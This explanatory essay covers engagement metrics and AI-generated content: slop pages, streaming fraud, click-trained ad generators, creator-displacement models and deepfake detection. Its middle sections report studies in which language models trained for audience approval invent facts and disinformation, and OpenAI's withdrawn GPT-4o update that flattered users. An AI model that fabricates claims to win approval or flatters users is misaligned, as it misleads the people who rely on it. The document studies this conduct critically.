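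Many of the captions asked for a reaction. Pages captioned pictures of imaginary bakers "This is my first cake" and asked for marks, and posts with that phrase collected more than a million interactions in about three months. Another popular line was "Made it with my own hands!" One page used it for a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, and got 209,000 engagements. Part of this engagement came from the many people congratulating the supposed makers, who didn't exist.

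Some pages seem to have bought or stolen their audiences. In December 2023, a page that had belonged to a touring band changed its name to "Life Nature" and began posting AI-generated images. The band had about 9,400 followers, and the page gained 328,900 more in one week. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the page. Of the 120 pages, 46 had changed their names, and some gained huge numbers of followers before posting anything that could explain the growth.

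Like 404 Media, DiResta and Goldstein suspected that Facebook's ranking helped these images spread. Posts from pages users didn't follow had risen from 8% to 24% of feed views in a little over two years, though that figure covers all posts, not just AI images. The researchers looked for pages with many AI images, so their sample can't show how common such pages were. For most posts they could see the number of reactions but not the number of views, so they couldn't tell an image that 1% of viewers liked from one that 20% liked.

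### What changed when platforms paid for engagement

Most of the spam pages in that study made money by sending people to websites full of ads. Facebook's own payments rewarded page owners more directly. In a tutorial quoted in 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, an Indian YouTuber said that an AI image of a starving man covered in insects had got 700 likes within hours and "must have earned $100". People who teach others to earn money this way have a reason to exaggerate. At the rate he gave, $100 per 1,000 likes, the image would have earned $70, and at the $10 rate that 404 Media reported elsewhere, it would have earned $7.

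Facebook has since combined its payment schemes into one invitation-only programme. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025. In March 2026 Meta said it would put more emphasis on watch time, deeper engagement and "qualified views" (views it considers eligible for payment). Meta doesn't disclose how it weights these measures or how much of the money goes to AI-generated posts. The change probably makes begging for likes less profitable, but paying for watch time also rewards videos that withhold their endings.

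Reporters and researchers have since found more page owners who appear to treat such content as a business:

- The BBC traced many AI-generated images of Holocaust victims to a group of creators in Pakistan who worked together to earn money from Facebook's programme.
- EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025) describes other pages with similar images, which posted 10 to 50 times a day and apparently copied one another's successful posts.
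- ISD's *Hate for profit* found a commercial network in Sri Lanka that posted anti-migrant content for a British audience. The people behind it also sold training in how to make money from political posts and AI-generated images.

When pages copy a post that did well by luck, its subject could appear to be in more demand than it is. Ten imitations add to the subject's total engagement even if each does no better than an ordinary post.

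Payment schemes can also attract bots. Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop* reports that people in Vietnam programmed large numbers of AI bots to collect likes and payments through X's revenue-sharing scheme. Those likes are a worse guide to taste than any engagement in the model by Immorlica and colleagues, where every item has to offer a viewer something. Bad content doesn't drive bots away, so nothing limits how bad it can be.

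These investigations started from suspicious accounts, so they can't show what share of paid content is deceptive. They also rarely include an experiment that separates the effect of payment from that of cheap generators, which spread at about the same time. The evidence linking payments to AI slop is mostly what page owners say and teach, and that many of them post about countries where they don't live. This is good evidence of their motives, but it doesn't show how much less they would post without the money.

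### Half the uploads, almost none of the listening

The French music streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, which Wendel (2026) wrote for the company. These tracks made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

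In streaming fraud, someone uploads music, has bots play it and collects the royalties. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, so it is safer to spread them over 100,000 songs at ten plays each. AI music generators make it cheap to produce that many songs.

Of every 1,000 streams on Deezer, 10 to 30 come from fully AI-generated tracks. If 85% of those streams are fraudulent, only 1.5 to 4.5 are genuine. Genuine listening to AI tracks would then be less than half a percent of all streams, even though a count of uploads might suggest that AI had taken over half of music.

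That comparison makes demand look weaker than it may be. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners have fewer ways to find them. New tracks also compete with decades of older music, and many new songs by people get hardly any plays either. A fairer test would compare AI-generated and human tracks from the same week, with equal chances of being recommended. The 85% is a maximum, and it comes from the year before the upload figures. Deezer also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

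*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a playlist of hundreds is weak evidence of demand, and people who switch services may not be typical. But the two results suggest that AI-generated music reaches many real listeners, most of whom probably don't know it.

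### Can platforms discount the fraud?

Defenders of engagement can reply that platforms already look for fraud and discount what they find. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments and announced in July 2026 that it would delete tracks linked to fraud, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026). Google researchers have looked for coordinated abuse on YouTube by analysing upload speeds and repeated templates across accounts. They found 50,000 clusters, which have since disappeared, according to 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. Advertisers are also getting stricter. Podnews' *Agencies agree to only buy on “engaged views”* (2026) describes an agreement among competing agencies.

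This reply is strongest where fraud is rare. If 2% of views are fake and the platform misses half of them, the error hardly matters. Missed fraud matters far more when most of the engagement is fake. Suppose a platform flags 850 of every 1,000 streams of AI-generated tracks as fraudulent and counts the other 150 as genuine. If its software catches only 90% of fraud, about 944 streams are fake and only 56 are genuine, so demand looks nearly three times as high as it is. Wrongly flagging real fans would make demand look too low.

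A platform with no bots could still draw the wrong conclusion from its engagement figures, because the other two problems would remain. As far as anyone can tell, the people who congratulated an imaginary baker were mostly real, and so are the listeners who make an episode a hit by chance.

A company that wants outsiders to trust its headline metrics could publish how much engagement it removed as fraudulent, separately for AI-generated and other content. That figure doesn't measure how much fraud got through, so the company would also need to let an independent auditor plant bots and report how many the filters caught. The auditor would have to use several kinds of bot, since filters that catch crude ones may miss those that imitate a person's listening habits.

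To check whether its most successful clips succeeded by luck, the company could show them to a new, randomly chosen audience and count only the new responses. It could also ask some of those viewers whether they got what the title promised, which would help detect clips tailored to the metric.

Another way to detect bought engagement is to compare how quickly a page's older posts gain likes before and after Facebook stops paying its owner. Most viewers don't know whether a page earns money, so the rate should stay about the same. A sudden drop would suggest that the owner had been buying engagement, unless Facebook had also begun showing the page to fewer people.

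Retention figures also include people who return to post for money. Someone who opens an app every morning to upload fifty clips counts as a retained user even if they never watch one. A company that cites retention as a reason to supply more AI-generated video should therefore report retention for people who only watch.

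## AI generators trained or steered by engagement data

The owner of a Facebook page who notices that AI-generated images of crab Jesus attract likes has to prompt the generator for more. A company that controls the generator can instead train it to produce content that attracts engagement. The company first uses past engagement data to train a reward model, which scores new content by how much engagement it is likely to get. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the generator produce more of what the reward model scores highly.

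The reward model takes the place of the audience, so the generator can produce millions of practice items that nobody sees. This makes training fast, but it creates another way for Goodhart's law to apply, because the generator may learn to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly.

### Ads trained on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used engagement data to train a tool that rewrites ads. An advertiser types a text and the tool suggests other wordings. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once.

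The tool's first language models learned by imitating example ads. To train their successor, AdLlama, the researchers took four steps:

1. They collected ads for which advertisers had tested several human-written texts with the same picture and target audience. A lasting difference in click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, would then come from the words.
2. They arranged the texts in about 7 million pairs and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner.
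3. They trained a reward model to give each text a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the winner.
4. They used reinforcement learning to make the generator write texts with high scores, minus two penalties.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

training target = r − β × (drift from the earlier model) − α × (length of the text)

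β and α set the weight of each penalty. The length penalty was added because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of the pairs it had not seen before, where random guessing would get 50%. This is partly because clicks are noisy. Each text needed at least 2,000 views, but if two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, the better one will be ahead after 2,000 views each only about 64% of the time.

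Even this weak reward model was good enough to train on at first, but after a certain number of training steps the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, although their scores could still go up. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a second reward model, trained on other data, and a small round of human ratings to decide which saved version of the generator to release.

A ten-week A/B test in early 2024 gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 US advertisers and an improved imitation model to the rest. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 6.7%. Both groups had an AI tool, so the test shows the benefit of training on clicks but not whether AI-written ads beat human ones.

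Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, presumably because they liked more of the suggestions. Training on clicks therefore made the text more appealing and increased the amount of it. The number of ads and the number of times people saw them did not measurably change, so the increase was all in different wordings of the ads. Some of the gain in clicks may come from these extra wordings, because Meta's delivery system shows the better-performing versions of an ad more often.

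The researchers used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They did not report whether the ads became less accurate. They ran only one round of training, starting from ads that people had written. They suggest also training the model on the results of AI-written ads, which would let it develop new styles and make it depend more on its own past output.

### Forty AI versions against ten human ones

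A company can also use engagement data to steer a generator without changing its parameters. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for marketing messages at Meta. The generator writes five versions of a human-written message, a model trained on an advertiser's past A/B tests ranks them, and the generator uses the ranking to write five more. After many such runs, people review the top version from each, and the approved versions go into a live experiment.

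In the main experiment, Meta sent 50 versions of a promotional email, ten human-written and forty AI-refined, to 5.1 million people. Meta divided the first batch of recipients evenly among the versions, then assigned more of the later recipients to versions that were doing well. The best AI-refined email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one.

The best of forty items will tend to beat the best of ten even if both groups are equally good. If open rates in both groups followed the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the highest rate among the forty would typically be about 13% above the highest among the ten. The best measured result is also likely to include some luck, as it would for the top clip among a hundred equally good ones.

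Chance can't explain much of this gap. If the three batches were the same size, each email first went to about 34,000 people. With an assumed open rate of 5%, chance would typically move a measured rate by 2% or 3% of its value, and would inflate the rate of the luckiest of the forty emails by about 5%. Lee and colleagues calculated their error bars from the first, evenly divided batch, before the system began favouring the leading emails. Two smaller experiments gave similar results, with the best AI-refined message ahead by 46.7% and 36.2%. Lee and colleagues do not report retesting any winner on new recipients, which would have been a cleaner check.

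The unequal group sizes are a bigger problem for some of their other evidence. They point out that the six best emails were all AI-refined, but so were 40 of the 50 emails overall, so this would happen about 24% of the time if the source made no difference. Eight of the top ten emails were AI-refined, which exactly matches their 80% share of the total. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human-written one, and at least two of those were human-written, so at most half of the AI-refined emails did.

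The AI versions stood out because a few did extremely well. Figures from the study's simulation imply that the best human-written email was only about 2% better than the human average, so thirty more emails like those ten would hardly have closed the 45% gap. But the human writers didn't get forty attempts or the critic's rankings, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from AI and how much from trying more varied messages.

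The critic predicted the results poorly. The email it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and the eventual winner was only 19th in its ranking. In a separate test, one round of refinement raised the score that an independent critic gave the messages by 0.36, but after three rounds the gain was down to 0.16. The team therefore stops after one round and uses the live experiment to choose the email. This is a sensible use of a weak prediction, but people decide whether to open an email before they read it, so the open rate reflects the appeal of the subject line more than the quality of the email. Lee and colleagues don't report purchases.

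### Rules based on twenty posts

A much smaller operation uses engagement data to update its generator's instructions. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes an AI pipeline that writes guides to AI tools and the social media posts that promote them. The pipeline published at least 26 guides in five months. An automated analysis of each post's engagement updates a strategy file, which lists rules for later posts and ideas not to try again.

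The analysis uses this score:

engagement = reactions + 3 × comments + 2 × shares

Readers have to comment with a keyword to receive a guide, so a comment is partly a request for the guide. The most successful post got 5,133 of its 5,670 points from comments. Someone who comments "VOICE" to get a guide to voice agents may not care how the post was written.

The two periods analysed so far contain only 16 and 20 posts, and the evidence for using keywords compares 18 posts that had one with two that didn't. Posts with a contrarian opening scored 1.83 times the average in the first period, so the system made such openings the default. In the second period their average score fell from 817 to 387.5, or about 1.3 times the new average, as one would expect if the first result was partly luck. Monthly average scores in the second period also ranged from 177 to 448, so a rule about openings could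 easily reflect when the posts appeared. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of topic and timing.

The pipeline can correct a bad rule while still using it, because the rule keeps producing posts whose scores may show that it is bad. For example, the pipeline had favoured openings about the creator's own story, and dropped that rule when four such posts did worst. But the ban on retrying discarded ideas makes it harder to discover that a good idea failed through bad luck, since the idea isn't tested again unless the human operator overrides the ban.

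Engagement also has limited influence on the guides' content. Every factual claim must come from an official source, and the operator approves both the outline and the finished guide. The researchers haven't measured how many errors get through or whether readers learn anything.

### Does training for approval make models less honest?

Meta's two studies don't report whether the messages became less truthful either. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who compared two versions of each text and explained their preferences. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to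 predict the audience's reasons.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, and the last two columns show the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged for the problem.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
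| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The problems arose even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

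The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% on the same task. Some of the headline pairs also combine different models. El and Zou set Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. In sales, Llama made false claims in about three more pitches out of 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated gradings of the untrained model's pitches.

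The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and false product claims still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people took part in only one comparison, where they preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 cases. This preference supports the gain in persuasiveness but not the link with deception. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalise an invented claim.

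A later study found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had language models argue for the prosecution in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to spot. A second language model played the juror and gave a probability of convicting. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that probability.

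After 100 training steps against a juror who started with a 10% chance of convicting, the models went from about one invented claim per case to more than six. They also became much more persuasive. The larger of the two main models raised the chance of conviction by an average of 37 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favor them over lying.

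The models could not necessarily identify their own inventions. When the researchers asked them whether their claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at identifying the false ones. Training a model to detect inventions did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from telling the model which methods were acceptable, showing it some honest examples and subtracting points for dishonest methods. The jurors were also simulated, and the reward was a change of belief rather than a click, so the study does not show how real audiences would respond.

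A system at the Chinese search company Baidu suggests that a commercial generator can be optimized for clicks without becoming less accurate. The system, which Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interactor*, writes descriptions for search ads, for example when someone asks whether black sesame can turn white hair black. Baidu deployed it in late May 2026, and more than 140,000 advertisers use it. Its reward is the sum of predicted click-through rate and two pass-or-fail checks, one for whether the ad contains useful knowledge and one for whether its claims match the advertiser's web page. The click-through predictions come from a model that Baidu updates daily with new clicks.

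In Baidu's own evaluation, 87% of the new system's descriptions were faithful to the advertiser's page, compared with 73% for its previous system, while predicted click-through rates stayed at about 12%. Both systems used the same kinds of reward, including a truthfulness score, so that score was not enough by itself. The improvement came mostly from giving the generator a detailed explanation of its errors and letting it revise the text.

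### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's May 2025 account, explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

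*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI A/B tested several versions of the update on a small group of users before releasing it. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt wrong and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and followed the user data, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

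HH also did well on daily return visits, which weakens the case for using retention as a safeguard against misleading clicks. Asking users for their opinion did not help either. People give a thumbs-up deliberately, but they are judging a single answer, often while still enjoying its flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

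The episode doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused flattery such as ChatGPT telling one user that the idea of a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with the ratings removed, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. The withdrawal also shows that users can help correct such a mistake quickly. HH reached everyone on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to drop it because of complaints and its own monitoring.

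However, the version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, by Altman's account. That version had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a rare harm could affect many of them.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

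## Effects on human creators and on reliable information

Engagement data from a platform's users can miss harm to creators and to the public. The potential size of that harm depends first on how much AI-generated content there is.

### How much content is AI-generated

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how common AI text is across the web as a whole. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through AI detectors. Detectors wrongly flag some human writing and miss some AI writing, so the team estimated both error rates from texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, then corrected the totals. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January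 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

The figure was 27.5% for the sites that other sites link to least, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% for the most heavily linked ones, such as the Internet Archive. Visokay and colleagues count pages, not readers, so a dog walker's home page counts as much as a newspaper's. AI-generated content therefore probably makes up a smaller share of what people read on the web than of what they publish there.

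New pages contain more AI text than old ones. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship in 35% of English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release. This figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10% to 15% of pages.

A widely reported figure for video comes from *The TikTok AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. A reviewer opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos by eye. The reviewer counted 294 of them (59%) as AI slop, meaning videos with obvious AI-generated visuals or low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. On a new YouTube account, the count was 104 of 500 Shorts (21%).

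Southern (2026) notes in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* that the 59% comes from a single account. TikTok shows newcomers broadly popular videos until it learns what they like, so a regular user who skips AI clips may see far fewer. The reviewer may also have influenced the feed, since stopping to inspect AI clips can lead the recommender to show more of them. But Kapwing's definition leaves out well-made AI videos, so the feed's total AI share could have been higher than 59%.

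Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, produced the often-repeated estimate that 41% of LinkedIn posts are AI-generated. The figure covers only posts of more than 250 words. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the rates for five platforms between April and June 2026:

| Platform | 50–250 words | More than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
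| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The data came from a Chrome extension that scans posts as its users scroll, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. LinkedIn supplied a third of the items scanned and 62% of those flagged. The overall AI rate was 13.8%, according to *As social networks fill up with AI slop*, so about a quarter of the LinkedIn items scanned were AI-generated. That share is lower than either figure in the table, probably because it includes comments, which people more often write themselves.

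Pangram's detector seems accurate. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* cites a University of Chicago study that found almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. The sample is a bigger concern, because people who install an AI detector may follow unusual accounts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier academic estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated.

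### When human and AI creators coexist

AI-generated items may get little attention even when they make up a large share of new content, so a large share doesn't mean that people have stopped creating. On Deezer, AI-generated tracks make up about half of new uploads but at most 3% of streams. Several research groups have modeled when people would keep creating or give up.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, assume that creators compete for attention on a topic and that the AI learns from what they make. In simplified form:

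AI output = a × (total human output)^b

a creator's share of attention = creator's output ÷ (total human output + AI output)

Output here combines quantity and quality. The number a measures how efficiently the AI uses data. The number b, which is between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the AI improves as people produce more. If human output is 100, a is 1 and b is 0.5, AI output is 10 and the AI gets 9% of the attention. If b is 0.9 instead, it gets 39%. With b at 0.9 and a at 10, it gets 86%.

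With a single AI competitor, the model settles into one stable outcome in which people still create, as long as the AI improves with human output at least as fast as the topic's audience grows. Better AI lowers total human output only by a limited factor, but some individuals may lose much more than others.

Human work has worse prospects if every creator can switch to the AI for free. Creators with the highest production costs tend to switch. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all of them switch, and only a few very efficient people keep working without the AI. In simulations, each of those few produced and earned more than before, but total human output fell.

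Yao and colleagues also construct a case in which two creators never settle on whether to use AI. One switches to AI, and the other responds to the tougher competition by making less. The AI then has less to learn from and gets worse, so the first creator goes back to working by hand. The other now has a reason to try AI, and the cycle starts again.

The model makes coexistence more likely than it may be in reality, because its AI produces nothing if people produce nothing. A real video generator trained on last year's clips would still work if everybody stopped filming. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) models an AI that catches up over time, and in some domains people eventually stop creating on each topic. The best they can do is delay that point and earn as much as possible before it.

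In *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025) model the choices of a platform that needs a fixed amount of content in each domain, such as sport or pop music. The platform can buy content from people or use what it has bought to generate more at almost no cost. They prove that no domain loses all its human creators, because the first few human items are cheap to buy and improve the generator the most.

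That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because human creators count as surviving even if a platform buys very few of their videos. Suppose a platform needs 110 videos about one sport and can generate k × √x videos from x human ones. If k = 1, it buys 100 human videos and generates 10. If k = 10, it buys about 44 human videos, and if k = 100, it buys about one.

Ai and colleagues also find that the platform may buy more content in some domains than its audience wants, such as extra photographs that help it generate videos. Some photographers could therefore do well even as viewers' demand for their pictures falls. They would depend on the platform's need for training data, which raises the question of how it should pay them.

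### What happens when platforms pay creators

Chaimanowong's *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) asks whether a platform can use payments to get the mix of content its audience wants. The model makes four main assumptions:

- Each creator makes one item on the same topic. Making it by hand costs money and gives an item in the creator's own style. A generator costs nothing but picks a style at random.
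- Creators' styles match the audience's tastes, so if everyone worked by hand, the mix would be right.
- The more items there are in a style, the less each one earns.
- The platform can't tell which items are AI-generated. It can only pay a fixed bonus to every item that earns at least a certain amount.

If the generator's mix of styles differs from the audience's tastes, no bonus of this kind can make the content match those tastes perfectly. With a perfect match, all items would earn the same, so AI-generated items would qualify for the bonus whenever handmade ones did. Working by hand would cost more and earn nothing extra, so everyone would use the generator and the match would be lost. The platform can get as close to a perfect match as it likes, but some AI-generated content always remains.

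An example with invented numbers shows how little of this a platform might notice. Suppose half the audience likes glossy pictures and half likes scruffy ones, but 90% of the generator's pictures are glossy. Suppose also that a handmade picture costs as much to make as it would earn in a perfectly matched market. With one of the formulas for likes that Chaimanowong uses, and no bonus, about 95% of the pictures are AI-generated and only 14% are scruffy. People who like scruffy pictures give 47% fewer likes than they would in a perfectly matched market, but people who like glossy ones give 31% more, so total engagement is only 8% lower.

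Large bonuses could reduce the AI-generated share of pictures to about 56%. In this example, a platform that keeps 40% of the revenue would spend more on those bonuses than it gained from the extra likes, although Chaimanowong argues that payments can raise a platform's profit. The model also leaves out creators who put some effort into steering the generator, and they might make the scruffy pictures more cheaply than anyone working by hand.

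Paying creators for training data can lead a marketplace to replace more of their work with AI output. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), Luo, Manzoor and colleagues model a marketplace, such as a stock-photo site, that sells the work of two creators alongside images from an AI trained on both. If the site doesn't pay for training data, the weaker creator stays only while her own sales cover her costs. The site wants to keep her data, so it keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to sell some. If the site has to share its AI revenue with her, she will stay even if she sells nothing, so it can raise the price of creators' work and move customers to the AI images.

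The table applies the model to invented numbers. The two creators' work has quality scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and the AI's images score 0.7. Creators receive 40% of the revenue, and each creator's cost of staying on the site equals 5% of their quality score.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 18% | 0% |
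| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 38% | 5% |
| Customers who use the AI | 44% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's profit | 0 | 0.10 |

The AI is no better or cheaper in the second column. Both creators earn more, but customers and the site are worse off. The outcome may still be good for the creators if they don't mind supplying data to an AI instead of making pictures for people.

The argument depends on creators being able to take their data with them when they leave. A site that could keep using old pictures would have less reason to protect creators' sales, whether or not it paid them for their data. Free feeds also have no price to raise, but a similar incentive might apply to visibility, because a platform that already pays creators for their data has less need to show their videos to viewers.

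Creators may also put in less effort if AI lets competitors benefit from their work. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) show in *Content Creation with Spillovers* that dividing attention by relative quality can then fail to produce any stable outcome. They propose basing each creator's reward on the quality of their own work, regardless of how it compares with others'. The platform would still have to measure quality, and if it used engagement to do so, creators would still have the same reasons to use clickbait.

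### Has human output fallen?

Field studies have found mixed effects, partly because they measure different things. One of the clearest declines was at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites research by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that found a 25% drop in questions within six months of ChatGPT's release. People who asked ChatGPT instead may have been happy with its answers, but later visitors lose the public answers they would have found, and those who would have written them lose a chance to learn.

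Zhang and colleagues themselves found the opposite effect when they studied Google's AI Overviews, which summarise an answer above the search results and link to sources. Google doesn't use Reddit's adult communities in these summaries, so the researchers compared those communities with general-audience ones before and after Google's large international expansion of the feature in August 2024. Across 105,012 communities, comments in the general-audience ones rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%.

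The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built around personal experience as in those built around facts. A summary can tell someone the capital of France, but a person who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still want to read the discussion. After Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, the experience-based communities' advantage in comments disappeared, and their advantage in the number of commenters shrank by 59%.

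These results hold only if nothing else changed differently for the two kinds of community. Bots are unlikely to explain much of the increase, since Pangram's data suggest that people write 98% of Reddit replies. The study found no clear effect on the number of new posts, so it shows that AI summaries can bring people into existing conversations, but not that they lead people to start more conversations.

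Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia page views by about 15%, and a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks from ordinary search results to other sites by 38%. Neither figure measures what people write. Sites that lose readers may end up with fewer contributors and less advertising income, but that could take years.

None of these studies tests whether AI-generated clips in a feed lead people to post fewer clips of their own. The A/B tests that platforms use to judge such clips are also badly suited to detecting this effect. Suppose a platform shows AI clips to 1% of its users, and a human creator loses 30% of her views from that group. Her total views fall by 0.3%, so she keeps posting. If the platform then shows AI clips to everyone, she loses 30% of all her views and may quit. The test measured viewers' reactions only while her clips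 were still available.

A better test would add AI clips for all viewers in some countries or subject areas but not in others, then compare how much people post in each over the following year. The platform would have to wait longer for these results than for watch-time data.

### False beliefs and doubts about real footage

A viewer who believes a fake video may watch it to the end and share it, which raises its engagement. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, measured how well people can tell AI-generated videos from real ones. In November 2025, they showed 973 Americans 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes, such as cats playing or glaciers melting. Half the videos were real, and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People judged 62.5% of them correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

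Participants showed almost no overall bias toward calling videos real or fake. Their results imply that they mistook about 38% of the AI videos for real and about 36% of the real ones for AI. The effect of these errors depends on how much of the feed is AI-generated. If half the clips are, about 37% of those that a viewer with these error rates accepts as real will be fake. If only 10% are, that figure falls to about 6%, but roughly five in six of the clips the viewer dismisses as AI will be real.

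Participants who were overconfident about their accuracy also tended to say they would share the videos. This is a correlation, and some people may be both confident and fond of sharing. Xue and colleagues also told participants to look for AI. People scrolling through an ordinary feed get no such instruction, so mistakes may be more common there, but real feeds also offer clues that the experiment left out, such as sound, captions and account names.

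Mistaking an AI-generated cat for a real one does little harm, and the study didn't test whether people came away believing anything false about health or the climate. But AI slop seems to be common in subjects where errors matter. In a separate check of 10,742 TikTok videos, Kapwing classed 35% of those under popular science and education tags as slop, compared with 34% for health and below 2% for fitness, music and fashion. Kapwing didn't check the accuracy of the videos as a whole, though one counting lesson for small children showed the wrong number of cookies.

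Children are unlikely to press "Not interested" over a counting error in a cartoon. A survey won't reveal errors that adults haven't noticed, as with Google's misleading Discover headlines.

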